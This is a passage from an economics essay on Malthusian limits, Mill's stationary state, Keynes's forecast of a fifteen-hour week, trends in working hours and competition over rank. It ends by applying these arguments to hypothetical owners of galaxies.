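Elites also used some of their surplus to raise more children. *The economics of early inequality*, a 2023 paper on how class divisions arose, models a society in which better-fed parents have more surviving children. If an elite has room for 100 people and raises 120 children, 20 of them have to become commoners, so the class survives but many of its families drop out of it.

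A large income for the elite also doesn't mean that much of it went to things the elite valued for their own sake. A king may have valued his garden that way, but his fortress was an investment in the struggle with other kings. A temple could be either, or both if it honoured a god and also made the peasants more obedient. Social tables record who received the income, not how they used it. Wu describes a model by David Levine and Salvatore Modica in which competition between states favours whichever arrangement gives the authorities the most resources for war. Early modern governments did spend most of their wartime budgets on war, though landlords and churches had incomes of their own.

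The best evidence of ordinary people enjoying a surplus may be the extra days off that English workers took after the Black Death. Between 1270 and 1440, daily wages rose by 161 percent, but yearly incomes rose by only 70 percent because people worked an estimated third fewer days. They took part of their gain as rest, and landlords and rivals did not take all of it from them.

### Bread, flowers and conquest

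Malthus's argument also leaves out goods that people enjoy but that don't help them raise children. *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018) divides consumption into bread, which people need to survive, and circuses, which are pure entertainment. If farmers learn to grow more bread, the population grows until each person has no more than before. If they learn to put on better circuses, nobody has more children as a result, so everyone can keep the benefit.

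Wu, one of the co-authors, calls the second good flowers in his own paper. In his model, long-run living standards are proportional to

(B/A)^β,

where B is how productive people are at making luxuries, A is how productive they are at making food, and β is the fraction of their budget that goes on luxuries. If β is one half, doubling B makes people 41 percent better off permanently. Doubling A makes them 29 percent worse off, because the extra people leave less land per head for growing flowers.

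Crops that Europeans brought home from other continents illustrate the difference. Wu cites estimates that tea, coffee and sugar had made the English better off by the equivalent of at least 16 percent of income by the end of the eighteenth century. Potatoes accounted for about a quarter of population growth in the Old World between 1700 and 1900. In England before 1800, cheaper barley and oats, the staples of the poor, raised population growth even though they were only about a tenth of the economy. Cheaper meat, wool and even wheat had little effect on population growth.

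War, disease and late marriage can also raise income in a Malthusian economy by slowing population growth. If disease killed one child in five just after its parents had finished raising it, each surviving child in the first example would cost 25 bushels, and income would settle at 125 instead of 100. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that something similar happened in Europe after the Black Death. Plague survivors earned more and bought more goods from cities, where death rates were high. They also paid more taxes, which funded more wars. Armies and merchants spread disease, so in their account rivalry between states left survivors richer despite causing great destruction.

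If population growth doesn't erode gains in luxuries, people before 1800 should have had far more of them. If people had spent half their budget on luxuries and improved at making them just 0.078 percent a year faster than at making food, living standards would have risen about 50-fold over 10,000 years. Wu thinks migration and conquest prevented this.

A village with many flowers attracts people from villages with more bread, and the newcomers' habits and skills dilute those of the village. Bread villages also produce the surplus people who settle or conquer other places, so ways of growing food spread faster than ways of growing flowers. With Wu's illustrative numbers, this is enough to cancel an advantage of up to 0.078 percent a year for luxuries. He got similar results from simulations of 100 regions, even when people copied only better techniques and never lost any.

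Wu's evidence comes mostly from towns. In northern Europe between 1600 and 1650, urban deaths exceeded births by 0.33 percent of the population each year, but towns still grew by 0.32 percent a year because people kept arriving from the countryside. This shows that people moved towards luxury even though some died as a result, but not that luxurious societies regularly fell to austere ones. Wu says there are hardly any data on migration at that scale. The puzzle might also have a simpler answer. According to Wu, Dutta and colleagues questioned in an earlier version of their work whether living standards stagnated at all.

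If Wu is right, spending on luxuries was dangerous because neighbours could move in or invade. A village that could have closed its borders and defended them easily would have kept its luxuries. His theory therefore supports the treadmill argument only where attack or migration is easy, so it is a weaker guide to owners separated by light years.

### Whether present abundance is an exception

Hanson thinks most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence again. His 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* attributes modern wealth to a short period in which income has grown faster than population. He argues that economic growth must slow, and that although people in rich countries now have few children, some groups, such as the Hutterites, grow much faster. He expects groups like these to grow faster than the economy unless strong central controls stop them.

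The title refers to the time of creation in Aboriginal Australian belief. Hanson thinks our descendants will see our era as a similar time of legend, when people were rich enough to act on false beliefs and on values that didn't help them survive or reproduce. Much of what this report counts as spending on valued ends would fit that description. He adds that our descendants will be basically happy despite their poverty, so he doesn't think everything worthwhile will end with abundance.

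The arithmetic supports Hanson's argument if fast-growing groups keep their children as members. A group of 50,000 that grew by 2 percent a year would number 8 billion in about 600 years. But a group that tripled each generation would stop growing if two thirds of its children left to live like everyone else. Hanson has become less sure how easily the old pressures would return. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written shortly before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, he says he hadn't thought much about how hard and painful that return might be.

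Recent history also counts against the first step in Malthus's mechanism. The economic study *Endogenous Fertility, Mortality and Economic Growth* notes that since the Industrial Revolution, developing economies have combined rising incomes with sharply falling birth rates. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that parents with more money began to spend it on educating a few children instead of raising many, and that women gained more say in the decision. One would expect this of people who can plan their families and want something other than as many descendants as possible. However, this pattern has lasted less than two centuries, which is shorter than the ten generations that the minority who wanted more children needed to catch up in the earlier example.

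A reader of Hanson's essay objected that reproduction is unlikely to be free everywhere. Whoever is in charge would restrict it where it caused problems, and some parts of the universe might belong to beings that don't want to reproduce. Resources could stay abundant in those places if fast-growing populations from elsewhere couldn't enter them.

Ownership could also protect a surplus. In Ashraf and Galor's model everyone receives the average output, so one family's extra children make every family poorer. Suppose instead that two families on the crowded island own ten orchards each. In every generation, the first family has a single heir and the second doubles in number. After five generations, the second family's 32 members share ten orchards, while the first family's heir still has ten to himself, which is half the island's resources.

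Agents that plan their reproduction could limit it, as the first family does, and keep spending their income without losing any orchards. Preindustrial elites came close to this as a class, since they were few and held much of the surplus for centuries. But they also had to pay soldiers to protect it from poorer people, just as the 32 cousins with a third of an orchard each have an obvious reason to seize the first family's orchards.

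## Working hours, rank and the forecasts of a leisured stationary state

An economy that has stopped growing can still be comfortable if people limit their numbers, as the first family on the island does. The philosopher John Stuart Mill used this point in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) to defend the stationary state, an economy whose capital and population no longer grow. Earlier economists had seen that growth must end in such a state, and most of them dreaded it. Adam Smith assumed that ordinary people would be poor once wealth stopped increasing. Mill answered that they would be poor only if they had too many children, and that growth couldn't prevent poverty in that case either.

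He expected the richest countries to reach this state very soon if invention stopped and they no longer sent their surplus capital abroad, and thought most people would be better off in it. He disliked the view that "struggling to get on" was the normal condition of human beings. He also saw no reason to celebrate when people who already had more wealth than anyone needs became able to buy twice as many things that give little pleasure except as signs of wealth. In the best state, he wrote, nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody has reason to fear being pushed back by other people's efforts to get ahead.

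The end of growth wouldn't produce that state by itself, since people can want to be richer than one another in an economy of any size. Mill relied on education to change what people wanted and on law to limit inheritance. He suggested capping what anyone could receive by gift or inheritance at enough for a modest independent living, so that large fortunes would have to be earned within one lifetime. He thought inventions could then shorten the working day, though he doubted that all the machines built by his time had lightened anyone's work.

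Mill made one exception, that a country should not fall far behind its neighbours in production and accumulation, because its independence might depend on keeping up. He thereby conceded a good deal to the treadmill argument, since a single ambitious country could then oblige all its neighbours to keep growing.

### Keynes's forecast for 2030

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high. If there were no major wars or large increase in population, the struggle for subsistence would be over, or nearly so. People would share out the little work that remained, and a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy their habit of working.

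Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as hunger, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they can satisfy only by rising above others. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. His forecast depends on people being able to satisfy their absolute needs and then turning their energies to other things. He didn't explain why the wish for superiority wouldn't keep them working.

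Keynes illustrated compound interest with the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spanish ships and brought home in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of it. Keynes supposed that the investment earned 6.5 percent a year, and that Britain brought half of this home to enjoy and reinvested the other half. He calculated that by 1930 the sum would have grown to roughly £4 billion, about the value of all Britain's foreign investments. (At exactly 3.25 percent it comes to about £2.9 billion.) An investor who reinvested the whole 6.5 percent for 350 years would have had £150 trillion, far more than the whole world was worth. In practice, nobody could have reinvested everything at that return for so long, so Britain could spend half its yield for centuries without such an investor overtaking it.

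Keynes expected that once accumulation no longer mattered, people would see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He mocked the man who cares only for distant results and loves his cat's kittens' kittens instead of his cat. But he also thought that avarice would have to remain respectable for at least another hundred years, because it was useful. Accepting avarice until then is the Eudaimonians' plan on a small scale, and Keynes saw a risk in it. He feared that people had been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy, and he thought most of the idle rich of his day had used their leisure badly.

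### What happened to incomes and hours

Keynes's forecast has four years left. Output per head is now more than seven times its 1930 level in the United States and more than four times in Britain. He was therefore right about income, even though a world war broke out within ten years and the world's population has quadrupled.

He was wrong about hours. A fifteen-hour week with no holidays comes to 780 hours a year. The table shows average annual working hours in five countries. The figures for 1870 and 1929 cover full-time production workers and come from *The times they are not changin’* (Huberman and Minns, 2007). Those for 2000 and 2024 are OECD estimates for all workers, including part-timers, compiled by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute, in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026).

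| Country | 1870 | 1929 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,316 | 1,880 | 1,796 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,257 | 1,526 | 1,512 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,198 | 1,542 | 1,491 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,128 | 1,465 | 1,331 |
| Netherlands | 3,274 | 2,233 | 1,486 | 1,445 |

JILPT warns against using the recent figures to compare levels between countries, but the trends are clear enough. Since 1929, working hours have fallen about 60 percent of the way to Keynes's 780 a year in Germany, about half of the way in Britain and about a third in the United States. The growth of part-time work makes these declines larger than they would be for full-time workers alone.

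Keynes's forecast was more plausible when he made it than it appears now. Between 1913 and 1929, annual hours in Britain fell from 2,656 to 2,257, and at that pace they would have reached 780 in about 1988. Huberman and Minns regard the interwar years as exceptional because political and social pressure after the First World War had quickly shortened the working day. At the pace since 2000, Germany would need another century to reach 780 hours, the United States nearly three and Britain more than twelve. OECD (2026) reports that the fall in hours per worker has slowed.

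The fall in hours per worker also overstates the gain in leisure, because more people now have jobs. Ramey and Francis (2009) estimated how Americans of all ages divided their time between paid work, housework, school and leisure from 1900 to 2005. The average worker's week fell from 53 hours to less than 38. But between the ages of 25 and 54, women's additional paid work fully offset the decline in men's. Among people under 25, time spent on school rose by almost as much as paid work fell. Housework per person fell by only half an hour a week, because men did more of it as women did less.

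Average leisure over a lifetime rose from an estimated 39 hours a week for Americans born in 1890 to 43 for those born in 2000. After 1930, leisure grew by 3 percent while output per hour grew 5.6-fold. People aged 65 and over gained the most, with 14 more hours of leisure a week than in 1900. Total leisure over a lifetime increased by almost half, mainly because people lived longer. Americans got some of the leisure that Keynes predicted, but most of it came as extra years of life and retirement.

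Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that leisure among working-age Americans grew by four to nine hours a week between 1965 and 2003, depending on what they counted as leisure. Ramey and Francis find a smaller increase, mainly because they treat most child care as work. Both increases are much smaller than Keynes expected.

### Why people didn't take more time off

Higher pay gives a worker a reason to work less, because she is richer and needs the money less, but also a reason to work more, because she gives up more pay for each hour off. Which effect is stronger depends on k, the earlier measure of how fast extra spending loses value. If k is 1, doubling her wage leaves the value of an hour's pay unchanged, so she works as long as before. If k is 2, the value of an hour's pay halves, so she works fewer hours.

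Suppose every hour of work is equally unpleasant. Her best working week is then proportional to

w^((1 − k)/k),

where w is the hourly wage. British production workers had a 47-hour week in 1929. With k at 2, an eightfold rise in the wage would shorten it to 17 hours, close to Keynes's fifteen. With k at 1, it would stay at 47 however rich people became. In this model, the American figures suggest a k close to 1. The question is why extra income has stayed so useful.

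One reason is that there are new goods to buy. In 1930, even someone with eight times the average income couldn't have bought antibiotics or a seat on a jet. According to Huberman and Minns, European unions pressed governments for shorter hours after the Second World War, while American unions stopped doing so as workers rushed to buy consumer goods. But inventions such as television also made free time more enjoyable, so new goods don't clearly make people work longer.

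Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality for the fact that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, arguing that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. If so, many workers never received the income that was expected to lead them to stop working. But inequality can't explain why the people who did receive it kept working. According to Eurostat's *Average work week nearly 36 hours in the EU in 2025* (2026), managers in the European Union worked an average of 40.6 hours a week in 2025, while workers in the least skilled occupations averaged less than 32.

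Inequality may also lengthen working hours. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argue that people who work longer move up the pay scale, and that moving up is worth more where the scale is steeper. Huberman and Minns find that unequal pay in North America and Australia also went with longer hours before 1900. Political power also affected hours. After Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893, new laws cut the working week.

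A more cheerful explanation is that work has become more pleasant. In a 1985 survey reported by Ramey and Francis, Americans rated their enjoyment of paid work at 7.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, below television at 7.8 but well above laundry at 4.8. Ramey and Francis suspect that the average office worker today enjoys work more than the average factory worker did in 1900. If so, part of the working week is spending in the sense used here, because people value it for its own sake. But an average can hide large differences among workers, and a 1985 survey can't show how people would have rated factory work in 1900.

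The remaining explanation, which Keynes left open, is that people work longer to keep up with the consumption of the rich. Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park propose this explanation, which predicts that hours rise with inequality. Bell and Freeman's theory makes the same prediction, so figures on hours alone can't show whether people seek promotion for the money or for the rank.

### When everyone works more and nobody moves up

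A positional good is one whose value depends on having more or better of it than others do. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he argued that as societies grow richer, people compete more for things that growth can't multiply, such as senior jobs and houses in beautiful places. Suppose a hundred families want the ten houses on a lake. If all their incomes double, the same ten families get the houses and pay twice as much for them.

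Hirsch also applied the argument to education. If an employer takes the ten best-qualified of a hundred applicants, and all hundred study for another year, the same ten people get the jobs a year later. Young Americans worked less over the twentieth century, but school took up nearly all the time this freed. Some of that schooling taught them useful things and some only kept them from falling behind other applicants, and it is hard to measure the share of each.

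Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, compares such contests to arms races in *Luxury Fever* (1999) and other books. A small game shows how such a contest can lengthen the working week. Two neighbours can each work 30 or 40 hours. The goods bought with the extra pay are worth 1 to each of them and the lost free time is worth 2, so neither would work longer for the goods alone. But each also gains 2 from being richer than the other and loses 2 from being poorer. The table shows one neighbour's gain or loss compared with both working 30 hours.

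| Her hours | Neighbour works 30 | Neighbour works 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | −2 |
| 40 | +1 | −1 |

Each neighbour gains by working 40 hours, whatever the other does, so both work 40 hours. They end up as equal as they started, and each is worse off by 1.

The game assumes that people compare their possessions but not their free time. If neighbours envied a long holiday as much as a new car, working longer would raise a person's rank in possessions but lower it in free time, so nobody would have a reason to work longer for rank. Frank's argument for limiting these contests therefore depends on people caring more about rank in some things than in others.

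He also thinks people can get into such a race without wanting to feel superior. Parents who want their child to attend a decent school may have to buy a house in an area that other parents are also trying to afford. A suit that looked smart at a job interview ten years ago may look shabby beside what the other candidates wear now. In these cases, people need to keep up with others to get something they would want anyway, which makes Keynes's division between absolute and relative needs hard to apply.

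### How much people care about rank

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) tried to measure people's desire for rank in *Is More Always Better?*, a survey of 257 students, staff and faculty at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose $50,000, accepting half the income to earn more than others.

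People answered very differently about holidays. Given a choice between two weeks off while others had one and four weeks off while others had eight, only about a fifth chose the two weeks. People cared most about rank in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor. A later representative survey of Swedes by Fredrik Carlsson, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson (2007) also found that people cared a great deal about relative income and cars, but little or not at all about relative leisure.

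These answers support Frank's assumption, but the choices were hypothetical. People who had to live on half the income they could have had might regret the decision. Some respondents may also have doubted that prices would stay the same, since in real life a person surrounded by people with twice her income would struggle to buy a good house. Half of the Harvard group preferred the higher income even though it would have made them poorer than everyone else.

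Studies of happiness disagree in a similar way. Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that economic growth doesn't make a country happier, because people judge their income against that of others. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008), with data on many more countries, found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and that income and satisfaction are related about as strongly between countries as within them. If only rank mattered, average satisfaction would be the same in rich and poor countries. But Erzo Luttmer (2005) found that Americans with a given income report being less happy when their neighbours earn more. Both absolute and relative income seem to matter, and the dispute is over how much each does.

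The proportions make a large difference to working hours. Suppose a person's satisfaction from income is

ln c − a × ln C,

where c is her own spending, C is the average spending of everyone else, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much rank matters. If she alone doubles her spending, she gets the full benefit. If everyone doubles theirs, each person gets only 1 − a of it.

Each worker takes C as given, so she treats the whole benefit of her pay as a gain. If every hour is again equally unpleasant, people work 1/(1 − a) times as long as would be best for them all. If a is one half, they work 40 hours a week when 20 would be better for everyone; if a is one tenth, 36 would be better. The wage doesn't affect this result, so in this model growth never shortens the week.

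### Taxes, laws and customs that slow the race

In the game with two neighbours, a tax of 1.5 on anyone who worked 40 hours would end the race. Working 40 hours would then give one neighbour −0.5 if the other worked 30 and −2.5 if the other worked 40, so she would do better with 30 in both cases. The other would decide the same way, and neither would pay the tax. In the model with many workers, a tax on earnings at the rate *a*, with the proceeds shared equally among everyone, brings hours down to the level that suits them all. If *a* is one half, the tax takes half of earnings. Economists can't measure *a* precisely, which makes it a weak basis for such a strong conclusion.

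Frank recommends taxing spending instead. A family would report its income, subtract what it had saved, and pay tax on the rest at rates that rose with the amount. If the tax led all rich families to build smaller mansions, their houses would still rank the same relative to one another. The tax would reduce competition over houses and cars. But if people compared fortunes, it would encourage them to accumulate even more, because it exempts what the treadmill argument calls investment. Mill's cap on inheritance is better suited to competition over fortunes because it limits how far a lead can grow over several generations.

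Laws on working time directly affect how much people compete by working longer hours. By 2000, German workers had 42.5 days of holiday a year, including public holidays, and Americans had 20. Huberman and Minns calculate that this difference accounted for almost half of the gap in annual working hours. European governments had required employers to give paid holidays, while the United States had no legal minimum.

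Custom can limit working hours alongside law. Alberto Alesina and his co-authors suggest that Europeans like to take time off together, since a holiday is worth more when family and friends have one too. That would make free time the opposite of a positional good, and if enough people stop working in August, others have a reason to join them.

Like Bostrom's tax on minds that never rest, these remedies work only where someone can enforce them. A government can stop its citizens from outworking one another, but not other countries from outworking them. In May 2025, the German chancellor Friedrich Merz told Germans that they would have to work more, and that a four-day week and "work-life balance" would not maintain their prosperity (Fortune, 2025). He was speaking about a stagnant economy, not about rank, but Mill's exception for countries that must keep up with their neighbours would give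 any government a similar reason to discourage leisure.

### Rank when machines do the work

Working longer raises a person's rank only if somebody will pay for her work. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom takes up Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week and considers a world in which machines do every job better and more cheaply than people. The wish to be richer than others might still be insatiable, but it would no longer give anyone a reason to work. Paid hours would fall past fifteen a week to zero, because nobody would pay for human work.

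Bostrom allows some exceptions. Customers may prefer a song or a piece of furniture because a human made it, however good the machine's version is. People could also compete in games and sports whose rules require their own effort. These contests could continue forever without using many resources, and people who enjoy competing might value them for their own sake.

Contests over wealth would probably take a different form. If Trammell and Patel are right that full automation leads to ever-increasing inequality, a person with little capital could not work her way up, and rank would depend on how much people inherited and how much of it they saved. The rich could no longer get ahead by working longer hours, so they would compete by spending less. Someone who wanted the largest fortune would behave just like an expander, so the locust problem would also arise in finance.

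What people compare therefore matters as much as how strongly they care about rank. Someone who wants the longest yacht has to spend, so he loses share of total wealth to people who save, while someone who wants the largest fortune gains share as long as he keeps saving. If both kinds of people exist and pass on their tastes, competition over thousands of years would favour those who hoard.

### Agents that want a larger share than others

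Suppose ten owners each hold a tenth of a galaxy and care only about the fraction they hold. If their resources grow a thousandfold, each still has a tenth and is no better off. Their fractions always add up to 1, so one owner can gain only if another loses, and more resources can't end the competition between them.

Such owners would also have no reason to disarm. Two equal rivals with decisive weapons could each double what they have to spend by giving up the weapons. But if they cared only about their shares of the total, they would gain nothing by doing so, since each would have half either way.

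Very few people care only about rank. Even those who chose the lower income in the Harvard survey would presumably prefer to be both ahead and rich. An owner who cares mostly about rank and slightly about comfort still gains from disarmament, since it leaves his rank unchanged and gives him more to spend. Owners with mixed motives can therefore make agreements that owners who care only about rank would refuse.

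For agents with mixed motives, the share of wealth wasted depends on whether the value of rank rises with wealth. Suppose two people with 100 each compete for a position worth 20, under the same rule as in Dai's game. Each uses up 5, or 5 percent of her wealth. If their wealth rises to 1,000 and the position is still worth 20, each again uses up 5, which is now only half a percent. If the position is worth 200 by then, each uses up 50, which is still 5 percent. In the first case, growth gradually frees nearly everything for other uses. Keynes remarked that relative needs rise with the general standard of living, which suggests the second case, but even then 95 percent is left.

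People can also compete at different things, which lets more of them be near the top of something they care about than a single ranking would allow. If a thousand people all care about one ranking, only ten can be in the top ten, but all of them can be if they divide into a hundred pursuits with ten people in each. This works only if they care about their own pursuit and not about which pursuit ranks highest, and a person who is last of ten may find little comfort in being in the top ten.

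Distance would eventually limit these comparisons too, because an owner can envy a neighbour only if it knows roughly what the neighbour has. Once cosmic expansion has carried the other clusters out of sight, an owner that wanted the most galaxies in the universe could no longer find out whether it had them. Anything it saved to stay ahead could affect its rank only within its own cluster, where it would already be first if it were the only owner.
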